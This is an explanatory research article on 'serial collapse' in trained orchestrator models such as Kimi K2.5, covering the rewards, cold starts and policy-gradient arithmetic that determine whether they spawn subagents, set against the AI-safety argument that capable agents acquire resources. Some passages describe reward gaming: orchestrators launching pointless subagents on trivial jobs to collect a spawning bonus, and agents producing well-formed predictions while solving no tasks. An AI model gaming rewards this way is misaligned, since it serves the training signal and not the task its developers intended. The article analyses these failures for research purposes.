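# Serial collapse: why trained orchestrators need extra rewards to spawn subagents, and what this says about a drive to acquire helpers

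## Orchestrators, subagents and rewards

An orchestrator is a language model instance that receives a task and decides whether to do the work itself or delegate parts of it to subagents. Subagents are separate runs of a model, each with its own context (the text available to the model while it works). Spawning means creating one or more subagents. Developers who train orchestrators have run into a failure in which the model can spawn subagents but falls back to working alone, one step after another. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI calls this serial collapse in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on an orchestrator trained with an extra reward for creating subagents.

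Several of the developers who let models create subagents also rewarded them for doing so, because they found or feared that the models otherwise wouldn't. The failure is puzzling given an old argument from AI safety, which holds that a capable agent will tend to gather resources such as money or computing power because they are useful for almost any goal. Obedient helpers would seem to be such a resource, and an orchestrator needs only a short command to create one.

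### One task, done alone and with subagents

Suppose a user wants a table of twelve museums with five facts about each: opening year, architect, floor area, last year's visitor count and ticket price. All sixty facts are on the web, and none depends on another. Finding each fact takes two actions, a search and a visit to a page.

A single agent needs 120 actions in a row. Every page it opens is added to the same context, so by the ninth museum the context still contains material from the first eight. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for table-filling tasks of this sort and names two weaknesses of the single agent. The first is context pollution, the loss of performance as irrelevant material from earlier subtasks accumulates. The second is slowness, since the agent can't start on the ninth museum until it finishes the eighth, even though the two subtasks are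 independent.

An orchestrator with six subagents can give each of them two museums. The subagents work in parallel, each performing 20 actions and sending back a short message with ten facts. The total work is slightly larger than before, because the orchestrator has to divide the task and assemble the table. But the wait is only as long as about 20 actions plus a few more, and the orchestrator's context holds six short messages instead of dozens of web pages.

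Subagents can also be a resource in a literal sense, because they can enlarge the step budget. When the Kimi Team tested its orchestrator on WideSearch, a benchmark of broad information-gathering tasks, it allowed the orchestrator 100 steps and each subagent another 100. With only 100 steps, an agent working alone on the museums would run out after the fiftieth fact, while an orchestrator with six subagents would have up to 700 steps in total.

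Delegation can still go wrong because a subagent has little information beyond the orchestrator's instructions. If the instructions don't specify a unit for floor area, the table may end up half in square metres and half in square feet.

### What the spawn action looks like

A model uses a tool by writing a call in a fixed format. The software around the model carries out the call and puts the result into the context. Spawning works the same way. The Kimi orchestrator has a search tool, a browser and a way to run code, and beside these it has two tools for subagents. The first, `create_subagent`, takes a name and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The other, `assign_task`, takes the name of a subagent and the job it is to do. For the museums, the calls might read:

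```
create_subagent(
  name = "museum_researcher",
  system_prompt = "You look up facts about museums and give a source for each."
)
assign_task(
  agent = "museum_researcher",
  prompt = "For the Prado and the Rijksmuseum, find the opening year, the architect,
            the floor area in square metres, last year's visitors and the ticket price."
)
```

The orchestrator finishes dividing the work with five more `assign_task` calls, one for each remaining pair of museums. These calls can reuse the same named configuration because each one launches a new agent, and several agents can run at once.

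Spawning, then, is one of several actions the model can choose. *AOrchestra* (2026), which presents another orchestrator design, formally defines these actions as acting directly in the environment, delegating a subtask, or finishing. Serial collapse in the full sense can only occur where the orchestrator can act directly. Xu and colleagues gave their lead agent a single tool, `call_subagent`, to keep its context clean. That agent can delegate badly, or to one subagent at a time, but it cannot search the web itself, so its frequent use of subagents does not show that it prefers them.

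### Training on the result

Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model, called the policy, is to produce one output rather than another. The simplest training signal is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right or good. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made this approach prominent. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran programs against test cases. It also gave an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format, but otherwise left the model free to reach the result however it could.

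A score by itself does not show whether an attempt was good for the task in question. Group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), solves this by comparing attempts at the same task. The model makes a group of attempts, a checker scores each one, and the training algorithm computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

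The algorithm then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the model becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.

DeepSeek-AI used groups of sixteen attempts. If four are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The Kimi Team uses a similar method that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

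When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token (word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a spawn call is not scored separately. If three of sixteen attempts at the museum table use subagents and those three score above average, training makes their spawn calls more probable, along with everything else the model wrote in those attempts. If the three score below average, training makes spawning less probable, whatever the reason for the low score.

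The comparison also requires data on both spawning and not spawning from comparable situations, or assumptions about what would have happened under the missing choice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train such systems, points out that records of completed attempts are not enough on their own to determine what a decision to spawn contributed at a given point.

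### Auxiliary rewards, annealing and cold starts

An auxiliary reward is a reward for a behaviour, added to the reward for the outcome. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the model mixed languages while reasoning, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but the model's performance fell slightly. Developers use auxiliary rewards to get behaviour that the outcome reward does not produce, and that behaviour may not improve the outcome.

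Training can also give such a reward for spawning. The ParaManager system in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains on the sum of four signals: a correct answer, a valid format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity signal rewards parallelism by comparing the number of calls the orchestrator makes in one round with a threshold.

Suppose all sixteen attempts at the museum table fail, but the three that used subagents each get a bonus of 0.2. The average reward is then 0.0375, and because those three attempts are above it, group-relative training makes spawning more likely. The bonus can keep the model using subagents while it is still clumsy at it, until it is good enough for the results to improve.

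An auxiliary reward can also take over the training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this happening to agents that received an added reward for making predictions while they learned simulated household tasks. In the collapsed runs with data on this measure, the share of groups in which every attempt failed rose to 100 percent and stayed there. From then on, the prediction reward alone drove every update. One such agent produced perfectly well-formed predictions and solved no tasks. These agents were rewarded for predicting rather than spawning, but the same arithmetic applies to any auxiliary reward.

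The usual precaution is annealing, which means lowering the auxiliary reward's weight to zero during training so that only the result counts by the end. The Kimi Team did this with its spawning reward. The schedule matters, since the collapsed runs in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* included one where the researchers had annealed the added reward slowly. A behaviour that outlasts its reward isn't necessarily useful. It may persist because it improves results, or because training ended before anything reduced it.

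None of this helps if no attempt in any group contains a spawn call, because the bonus then has nothing to reward. The developer can fix this with a cold start, which means training the model on worked examples of the behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, so that at least some attempts include it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, wanted a model to reason along several paths at once, in a format with special tags. They used a capable model to write the examples. With instructions alone, it produced valid ones for about 84 percent of easy school problems but for none of nearly 18,000 harder ones. They therefore taught the format on the easy problems and relied on reinforcement learning to extend it to harder ones. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) gives the same reason for its own cold start, explaining that the tags do not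 appear in pretraining, so pretrained models cannot produce valid attempts for reinforcement learning to work on.

A cold start also limits what an observer can conclude from later spawning. If a model was first trained on a thousand examples of spawning subagents, it did not learn the habit from pursuing the task alone.

### Parallel agents and parallel thinking

The tags in *Parallel-R1* mark parallel thinking by a single model. When the model writes the tag that opens a parallel block, it pauses its main line of reasoning, writes several separate paths, summarizes them and continues. The paths typically try different ways of solving the same math problem. They have no tools, and their full text goes into the main context, so they don't save any space there.

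*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup somewhat closer to the museum example. A small model plays Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target number. The model can call `spawn()` to start child threads, each of which receives only the text that the parent passes to it. A child ends with `join()`, which sends a chosen message back. The separate contexts resemble those of subagents, but the children search through arithmetic and cannot reach anything outside the model.

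| System | What a branch can do | What comes back | Can the main model do the work without branching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Search, browse and use other tools in its own context | One message | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Search and read web pages in its own context | Its findings | No, its only tool is delegation |
| Pan and colleagues | Reason in its own context | A chosen message | Yes |
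| Zheng and colleagues | Reason along one path | The full text of the path and a summary | Yes |

Both kinds of system are hard to train because the model must use an outcome reward to learn when branching helps. Zheng and colleagues describe a dilemma in training parallel thinking that would apply equally to an orchestrator. A model rewarded only for correctness may take shortcuts and drop the more complex parallel strategy, but one that must use parallel paths to earn its reward may use them where they serve no purpose.

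Orchestrators that spawn subagents are better evidence about acquiring helpers than models that open parallel paths of reasoning. An orchestrator that spawns gains other workers with their own tools, contexts and budgets. A model that opens a second path of reasoning is closer to a person who tries a sum another way. If training makes such a model give up its parallel paths, we learn a good deal about reinforcement learning and much less about whether capable agents seek help. The evidence must therefore come mostly from orchestrators with real subagents, and little of it is public. Zhang, who examined 116 records up to May 2026 and kept 84 for the survey, found that the Kimi orchestrator was the clearest public example of one trained to orchestrate.

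### What needs explaining

An orchestrator is sometimes right to work alone. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Use Subagents* that subagents tend to help when a task splits into nearly independent parts, as the museum table does, and that a single agent often does better when the steps depend closely on one another. An orchestrator that spawns few subagents is under-spawning only if spawning more would have improved the result, or produced the same result sooner when speed matters.

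Where that condition holds, we need to explain why a policy that could do better with subagents ends up without them, even though its training rewards better results. We also need to ask what this failure is evidence of. An orchestrator may leave its subagents unused because it never learned to delegate well, because its reward doesn't count the time they save, or because it has no tendency to seek helpers. Only the last would count directly against the old argument, and all three can look the same from the outside.

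## Serial collapse in Kimi K2.5 and the reward used against it

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, with a mode called Agent Swarm, in which the model can direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls on one task. The company trained the orchestrator with its own method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which adds a reward for creating subagents to the reward for a good result. PARL also favours subagents by limiting how long an attempt may take and by using tasks that are too long for one agent.

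### Training the orchestrator with frozen subagents

In PARL, the subagents run on saved versions of the model from earlier in its training. Their messages enter the orchestrator's context as search results would. After each group of attempts, the training algorithm updates only the orchestrator and leaves the subagents' text out of the update. The Kimi Team calls the subagents frozen because their weights don't change.

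*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator. The first is that a final score is little evidence of what each agent contributed. If the finished museum table has a wrong ticket price, a subagent may have misread a page, or the orchestrator may have forgotten to ask for the adult price. When the subagents are frozen, training treats their mistakes as part of the environment, like bad results from a search engine, and the orchestrator learns to get good work out of them as they are. The second reason is stability, since if both learned at once, each would have to adapt to a partner that kept changing.

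To save computing power, the Kimi Team began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later. This may have made serial collapse more likely. Small subagents presumably make more mistakes, so delegating would have produced worse results early in training than later. An orchestrator that learned only from results could have stopped delegating before the larger subagents were introduced.

### The three terms of the reward

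The reward for an attempt is a sum of three terms:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here x is the task, y is the solution, and r_perf is the outcome reward. r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. The Kimi Team added it to counter serial collapse, which they describe as a local optimum, a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would do better. r_finish is the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. The Kimi Team gradually reduces the weights of r_parallel and r_finish, λ1 and λ2, to zero.

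The Kimi Team has not published the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that λ1 and λ2 both start at 0.2, that r_parallel is 1 for any attempt with subagents and 0 otherwise, and that the museum table earns up to 1 for accuracy. Working alone, the orchestrator gets 0.5. With six subagents it gets only 0.4 for accuracy, because its instructions are still vague, but it also gets 0.2 for spawning them and 0.2 because all six finish their jobs. The total is 0.8, so training makes spawning more likely even though it produces a worse table. Once both weights are zero, only accuracy is rewarded. If practice has raised the accuracy of the delegated table to 0.8, spawning still earns more than working alone. If it is still at 0.4, training makes spawning less likely, and the habit will fade if training continues long enough.

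A reward for creating subagents also gives the orchestrator a reason to create useless ones. The Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism and uses r_finish to counter it. In the example, the orchestrator could launch six subagents on meaningless jobs that never finish, fill in the table itself and get 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Without r_finish, that would beat real delegation, which would get 0.6. With r_finish, real delegation gets 0.8. But r_finish is only a partial fix, because a job can be both pointless and easy. Six subagents that each finish a trivial job would bring the total to 0.9, more than real delegation gets. Annealing removes this incentive, since useless subagents add no reward once the weights reach zero.

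The formula also does not specify the value of r_finish when an attempt has no subagents and therefore no subtasks to complete. If it is zero, as the example assumes, the second auxiliary reward also favours spawning.

### Critical steps

The Kimi Team measures the length of an attempt in critical steps. The name comes from the critical path in parallel computing, the longest chain of operations that have to follow one another. An attempt consists of T stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that run at the same time:

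CriticalSteps = Σ (t = 1 to T) [ S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t) ]

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one. S_sub,i(t) is the number of steps subagent i takes in that stage. The formula uses only the largest S_sub,i(t) in each stage, so subagents that take fewer steps don't add to the stage's length.

For the museum table, suppose each of the sixty facts now takes a single lookup. An orchestrator working alone needs 60 steps for the lookups and one for the answer. If it launches six subagents in one step and gives each two museums, every subagent needs 10 steps. The total rises to 62 steps, but the critical steps fall to 1 + 10 + 1 = 12.

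| How the orchestrator arranges the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does all 60 lookups itself | 61 | 61 |
| Gives all 60 to one subagent | 62 | 62 |
| Gives 10 each to six subagents, one after another | 67 | 67 |
| Gives 35 to one subagent and 5 each to five others, all at once | 62 | 37 |
| Gives 10 each to six subagents, all at once | 62 | 12 |

The uneven split, in which one subagent gets seven museums and the other five get one each, takes about three times as many critical steps as the even one. A low count therefore depends on dividing the work evenly as well as running subagents in parallel. Running six subagents one after another takes 67 critical steps, more than working alone, because the orchestrator uses a step to launch each one.

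Zhang's description of the measure as penalizing false parallelism is a little too strong. If the orchestrator added forty more subagents to the even split and each repeated one lookup, the total would rise to 102 steps but the critical steps would stay at 12, so the measure would neither reward nor penalize the extra subagents.

### Other pressures toward spawning

During training, the Kimi Team limits critical steps instead of total steps. If the limit for the museum table were 40, an orchestrator working alone would run out of steps with about a third of the table still empty, while either of the parallel divisions would finish. The delegated attempts would then get a higher r_perf, so training would favour spawning even with λ1 at zero, as long as some attempts included it. According to the launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, the limit is meant to "further force parallel strategies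 to emerge" by making sequential work impractical.

The Kimi Team also chose tasks that favour parallel work, although the prompts do not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. It wrote synthetic prompts for wide searches, which cover many independent sources, and for deep searches, in which several lines of reasoning come together only at the end. It added tasks modelled on real work, such as analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. A single agent would struggle to complete these tasks within the limits on steps and tool calls.

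The Kimi Team directly rewarded the model for spawning subagents, the first step in working in parallel, then selected tasks and a limit under which working serially tended to fail. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a help page for users, presents parallel work as something the model discovers by itself, which is true only in the sense that the prompts didn't spell out the strategy.

The orchestrator's prompts also encourage it to spawn subagents. In the Kimi Team's tests, the description of the `assign_task` tool advises launching several agents concurrently "whenever possible", and the system prompt asks for the highest efficiency. If the same wording was in place during training, it would have made spawning more common from the beginning. One demonstration in *Kimi K2.5* includes a more direct instruction. A user asks for a web page about a complete playthrough of the video game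 *Black Myth: Wukong*, recorded in 32 files totaling 24 hours. The orchestrator creates 32 subagents, one for each file, and later nine more to cut clips. Its written reasoning refers to a file of standing instructions to use parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more, so the demonstration may not show that the model reaches for helpers on its own when it sees a large job.

Because so many parts of the training favoured parallel work, it is hard to say what r_parallel contributed. The Kimi Team may have seen orchestrators collapse even with the long tasks and the limit on critical steps in place. That would be surprising, because the policy would have failed to learn a strategy that its outcome reward clearly favoured. Or the team may have seen the collapse in earlier experiments without these measures, where working alone put the orchestrator at little disadvantage. The collapse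 would then be much less surprising, and r_parallel might have become unnecessary once these measures were added.

### What serial collapse refers to

Moonshot's documents and the press describe serial collapse slightly differently. In the technical report, the orchestrator "defaults to single-agent execution", and the launch post adds that it does so despite having parallel capacity. This most naturally means that the orchestrator creates no subagents and does the work itself.

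According to Moonshot AI's help page, however, the orchestrator hands everything to a single subagent, which does the whole job slowly. In this account, the orchestrator obtains a helper but fails to divide the work. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5, claims most powerful open-weight model* describes a fallback to sequential execution even when parallel capacity is available. That could mean the orchestrator works alone, or that it creates several subagents but runs them one at a time.

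These differences matter a great deal when asking whether capable agents seek helpers. Only an orchestrator that creates no subagents has failed to acquire any. One that passes the whole job to a subagent has acquired a helper and relies on it completely, and one that runs six in turn has acquired six and scheduled them badly. The differences hardly matter to a developer who wants faster results, because all three behaviours take more than sixty critical steps on the museum table and one remedy might fix them all.

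The first reading is the most likely because it comes from the people who trained the model and fits their remedy. The report calls r_parallel an instantiation reward and explains that it works by encouraging the creation of subagents, which makes most sense if the orchestrator was creating none. The help page is written for customers and may simplify, but it describes the same reward as a check on whether "true parallelism" occurs, which would measure how many subagents run at once. The Kimi Team gives no formula for r_parallel that would show which reading is correct.

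### Results with subagents

The Kimi Team compared K2.5 working as a single agent with K2.5 as an orchestrator on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp contains research questions whose answers are hard to find. WideSearch tasks require tables of information, like the one about museums, and the score combines the share of entries that are correct with the share of required entries that are present. Swarm Bench, an in-house benchmark, covers open-ended web research, batch downloads, reading more than a hundred documents and writing texts of more than 100,000 words.

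| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents | Step limit for the orchestrator | Step limit for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 15 | 100 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 100 | 100 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 100 | 50 |

Subagents also saved time. On WideSearch, the Kimi Team found that the orchestrator reached a given score between 3 and 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The advantage grew as the target score rose from 30 to 70 percent. The single agent's time went from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a common baseline, while the orchestrator's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that baseline.

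Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp could be achieved without subagents. The single agent that scored 60.6 had a context of 256,000 tokens, and the Kimi Team counted a task as failed if the agent ran out of context. When the single agent could instead discard its accumulated history each time it passed a threshold, it scored 74.9, so this crude fix recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points. The orchestrator still scored 3.5 points higher and needed substantially fewer critical steps. The help page gives different BrowseComp figures, 15.9 percent for a single agent and 33.3 percent with subagents, but the report's figures are a better guide because only the report gives the settings behind them.

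The gain on the in-house benchmark also calls for caution, because the Kimi Team designed its tasks to suit splitting work among parallel subagents. The gain shows how much subagents can help in favourable conditions, but it is weak evidence of how much they help in ordinary work. On WideSearch, an outside benchmark, the gain was smaller, at 6.3 points.

The step limits also restrict what these tests can show about a tendency to spawn subagents. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator had only 15 steps of its own for questions that may take a single agent many more, so it almost had to delegate. On WideSearch it had 100 steps, which made working alone a more realistic option, but the Kimi Team does not report how often it did so.

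These results show that subagents are useful to K2.5 on broad searches. By the standard that spawning should improve the result or shorten the wait, an orchestrator that worked alone on WideSearch would therefore be under-spawning. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from PARL and how much from having subagents at all, because the trained orchestrator was compared with a single agent and not with an orchestrator that had the same subagent tools but no training in using them.

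### The missing comparison

The most useful evidence about serial collapse would be an ablation, a second training run identical to the first except that λ1 is zero throughout. If the share of attempts with subagents fell toward zero in that run and rose in the other, we would know that the orchestrator needed the extra reward. The Kimi Team does not report such a run, how often orchestrators spawned subagents without r_parallel, or the annealing schedule. The appendices define the subagent tools and give the step limits and test prompts, but they omit these training details. The report does include a controlled comparison for another design choice, the proportion of images and text in pretraining, with learning curves for three ratios.

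The only evidence for serial collapse in K2.5 is therefore the developer's own account. In the launch post, the Kimi Team calls it "a common failure mode", which suggests that they had seen it more than once, and they have no obvious motive for inventing such a problem. But they give no rate, so we cannot tell whether the orchestrator almost never used subagents or only used them less than the team wanted.

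The closest evidence is a pair of training curves in which accuracy rises smoothly and the average level of parallelism gradually rises with it. If the auxiliary rewards were shrinking over the same period, something else must have sustained the spawning, most likely the outcome reward under a limit on critical steps. That would fit the idea that the orchestrator needed extra reward to start using subagents and then kept using them because they improved its results. This is hard to confirm without the schedule, since λ1 might have stayed high for most of the run and reached zero only near the end.

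It is also unclear where the first spawn calls came from. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2.5 on example responses from its earlier models and from specialized in-house ones. The Kimi Team does not say whether any of these examples included subagents. If they did, the orchestrator had examples of spawning to learn from as well as a reward for it.

Zhang's survey similarly concludes that Moonshot's public documents, taken together, show that the company trained its orchestrator and shaped its reward, but lack the detail anyone else would need to reproduce the recipe.

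Moonshot's later releases have extended the system without filling this gap. *Kimi K2.6*, from April 2026, raises the limit to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps. The Decoder reported this as 4,000 steps for each subagent, but the help page says more than 4,000 tool calls for a whole task. The higher limit shows how many subagents the system can support, not how readily the orchestrator creates them. The help page attributes K2.6's abilities to PARL and repeats the account of annealing, again without giving numbers for the weights.

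Benchmark scores for K2.6 don't help much either. The Decoder gives 83.2 on BrowseComp, and Verdent, a software vendor and so a weaker source, lists 86.3 for the version with subagents. If the lower score belongs to a single agent that could manage its context, subagents added about three points, close to the 3.5 they added for K2.5 in the same comparison. *Kimi K3* (2026), published in July, describes a model with a one-million-token context, roughly four times that of K2.5. A single agent would run out of context less often, which should weaken one practical reason for using subagents.

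*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from outside Moonshot, tested K2.5 and nine other models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. All ten drew their subagents from the same pool of models, so differences in the results came mainly from the orchestrators. K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, the average number of subagents running at the same time. Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate rate, saved the most time through parallel work, and K2.5 saved no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. K2.5 ranked ninth of the ten in average accuracy. It did comparatively well at finding the causes of system failures and at a treasure-hunting game, where only GPT-5.4 scored higher. On tasks drawn from WideSearch, the benchmark on which Moonshot reports its largest time savings, K2.5 scored 12.05 and GPT-5.4 scored 38.67.

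The test can't show that PARL caused K2.5's high rate of parallel work and middling return, although one would expect both from an orchestrator whose training had made spawning a habit. Qwen3.5, a model from another developer, also had a much higher rate than most of the others, and Gao and colleagues think that both models respond more readily to a prompt that sets up parallel work. K2.5 was also directing unfamiliar subagents in an unfamiliar framework, which may have lowered its accuracy. More importantly, the framework bars the main agent from using tools or answering by itself and hides part of the task from it, so K2.5 had to delegate, as the lead agent of Xu and colleagues did.

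## Why rewarding only the result can leave spawning unlearned

The Kimi Team did not publish a training run without a spawning reward. But a short calculation shows how an orchestrator trained only on results can stop spawning, even if subagents would eventually have improved those results.

### A policy with one choice

Suppose a policy makes a single decision at the start of each task. It spawns subagents with probability p and otherwise works alone. An attempt with subagents succeeds with probability q1, an attempt without them succeeds with probability q0, and success earns a reward of 1. Spawning also earns a bonus b, which is zero if only the result counts. The expected reward is

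J = p(q1 + b) + (1 − p)q0

Training changes p indirectly, through a number called a logit. If the logit is θ, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so a logit of zero gives a probability of one half and a very negative logit gives a probability near zero. A small rise in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each unit of p adds q1 + b − q0 to the expected reward. Multiplying the two gives the gradient, the rate at which the expected reward changes with the logit:

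dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(q1 − q0 + b)

Reinforcement learning moves the logit in the direction of the gradient, and faster when the gradient is larger. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward, but this doesn't change the expected direction.

An orchestrator might spawn subagents in only one attempt out of a hundred. It succeeds 30 percent of the time with subagents, because its instructions to them are still vague, and 50 percent of the time alone. Without a bonus for spawning, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.3 − 0.5), or about −0.002, so training makes spawning even rarer. Any bonus above 0.2 makes the gradient positive, and a bonus of 0.3 brings it to about +0.001.

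Both gradients are tiny because p is tiny. If the orchestrator trains on groups of eight attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one spawn is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of groups, all eight attempts work alone, so comparing them doesn't change the spawn logit. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) similarly show in *Explorer-Zero* that when success on a task is rare, the group size needed for a good chance of getting both successes and failures grows in inverse proportion to the success rate. For an even chance of at least one spawn, a group needs 69 attempts at p = 0.01 and 693 at p = 0.001.

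An orchestrator that rarely spawns subagents learns to do so slowly, even when spawning is already the better choice. If q1 were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the gradient would be positive without any bonus. But with a constant step size, the spawning rate would take about eight times as long to reach 50 percent if it started at 1 percent as it would if it started at 10 percent.

With more than two options, the best one can become less likely at first. Suppose the orchestrator works alone in 98 percent of attempts and succeeds in half of them. In 1.9 percent it delegates with vague instructions and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and in 0.1 percent it delegates with good instructions and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The average success rate is 49.65 percent, so working alone is slightly above average. Because working alone is so common, its logit rises about eleven times as fast as the logit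 for good delegation, and the probability of good delegation falls. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Bad alternatives strengthen whatever the policy already does, they write, and escape can be exponentially slow. An earlier paper, *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), calls the trap a gravity well.

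### What practice has to achieve before the bonus ends

So far q1 has been fixed, but an orchestrator can get better at delegating. Suppose it needs 500 delegated attempts to raise q1 above 0.5. If it spawns half the time, it needs 125 groups of eight attempts. If it spawns one time in a hundred, it needs 6,250 groups, and p keeps falling in the meantime. The general problem is that a reinforcement learning agent's current behaviour determines the data it learns from next. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can hold an agent on a series of performance plateaus, learning one thing at a time when it would do better to learn several together.

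A bonus rewards the orchestrator for practicing spawning. Once annealing has removed the bonus, the direction of training depends only on whether q1 is above q0, which is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Stage of training | p | q1 | b | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, without a bonus | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Start, with a bonus | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.001 |
| Bonus gone, delegation has improved | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.048 |
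| Bonus gone, delegation has not improved | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.048 |

If practice has not raised q1 above q0 by the time the bonus ends, the habit decays about 24 times as fast as it did at the start, because it is now common enough for training to act on.

When q1 and q0 are equal, the gradient is zero and spawning stays as frequent as it was after training with the bonus. This happens when subagents save time without improving the answer and the reward ignores time. Training on an outcome reward then won't teach the orchestrator to start or stop using them.

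### Four causes of the same decline

Any of several causes can keep p low. Spawning may be rare because earlier training contained few examples of it. The orchestrator may delegate clumsily at first, and it may be hard to determine during training whether a spawn helped. Working alone may also be better for some tasks. The one-choice model represents some of these causes better than others.

It captures rarity through the factor p(1 − p), and early clumsiness as a q1 that starts below q0. But q1 is also below q0 when working alone is truly better, so the two cases look the same. In one example from *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation in office-style work, subagents achieved no parallelism and caused rework, and the job took 18 more steps than it took a single agent. Practice won't help if the subtasks don't separate. A temporary bonus for spawning can help distinguish clumsiness from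 unsuitability for delegation, because it gives the orchestrator practice it would not otherwise get. If spawning persists long after the bonus is removed, clumsiness was probably the obstacle.

The model works with averages, so it leaves out noise. Suppose delegation succeeds 60 percent of the time and working alone succeeds 50 percent. It takes about 96 delegated attempts for the ten-point difference to reach twice the standard error of the estimated success rate for delegation. At p = 0.01, collecting that many takes about 9,600 attempts, or 1,200 groups of eight. Noise alone doesn't reduce spawning on average, but it can hide the advantage of delegating until training ends.

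Subagents also add noise to the final reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that a subagent can write a useful report in an attempt that fails, and that a main agent can correct a misleading report and still succeed. Zhang adds that the shared final reward is harder to trace to any single decision in longer attempts.

Some developers have tried to make cleaner comparisons. *COLLATOR* (2026) describes an orchestrator that writes a complete plan for its workers. The training procedure changes one field of the plan, runs both versions and uses the difference in reward to judge that field. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes training that splits an attempt into branches at an orchestration decision and follows each one. If one branch spawned a subagent and the other didn't, their results could be compared from the same starting point, which ordinary records don't allow. The training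 system in *From Delegation to Coordination* scores each subagent's report separately, but the main agent still learns from the team's overall result, so the separate scores don't make it clearer whether delegating helped.

### An orchestrator that reverted to direct answers

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, from April 2026, describes a collapse in which rarity seems to have mattered most. Its orchestrator, ParaManager, is a 4-billion-parameter model that can run code, search for evidence, or call larger models to solve or review parts of a problem. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning twice, once after a cold start and once without one. For the cold start they used 4,470 records of successful attempts, favoring those that had recovered from a failed tool call.

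Without the cold start, the model rarely wrote calls that the software could execute, and most early attempts ended in errors. The model then drifted towards answering in a single turn without tools. The published curve plots the average number of turns, so it doesn't show how often the model called other agents or whether it stopped calling them before it stopped running code.

In addition to rewarding the outcome, training gave half a point when an attempt averaged at least 1.25 calls per round and another half point when it used at least three different tools. Together, these bonuses equaled the reward for a correct answer. In the one-choice model, a bonus that large easily outweighs the 0.2 deficit, so spawning should have become more common. The likely explanation is that only calls that worked were useful, and an untrained model made too few of them for the bonus to reinforce.

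Two other features of the system may have favored direct answers. The reward included up to a full point for keeping text length and tool cost within limits, which a short answer without tools earns automatically. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, also writes the final answer from the orchestrator's record. On its own, GPT-OSS-20B scores 70.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, while the small model scores 51.7 percent. If the collapsed run used the same setup, an orchestrator that stopped at once was passing the problem to a stronger solver, so the success rate without delegation was higher than the small model could have reached alone.

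Reinforcement learning worked much better after the cold start, and the average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.4 to 70.5. A version restricted to serial calls scored 66.5, about four points lower, so a policy that stopped making parallel calls gave up a useful ability.

### How the remedies compare

The one-choice model also shows how the usual remedies differ, since each of them changes a different quantity.

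| Remedy | What it changes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Raises p, and q1 if the examples are good | Spawning still declines if q1 stays below q0 |
| Auxiliary reward | Adds b | It has little to reward while p is near zero, and it may pay for useless spawning |
| Task selection | Lowers q0 relative to q1 | Learning stays slow if p is small |
| No option of working alone | Removes the choice | The orchestrator must delegate even where that makes results worse |

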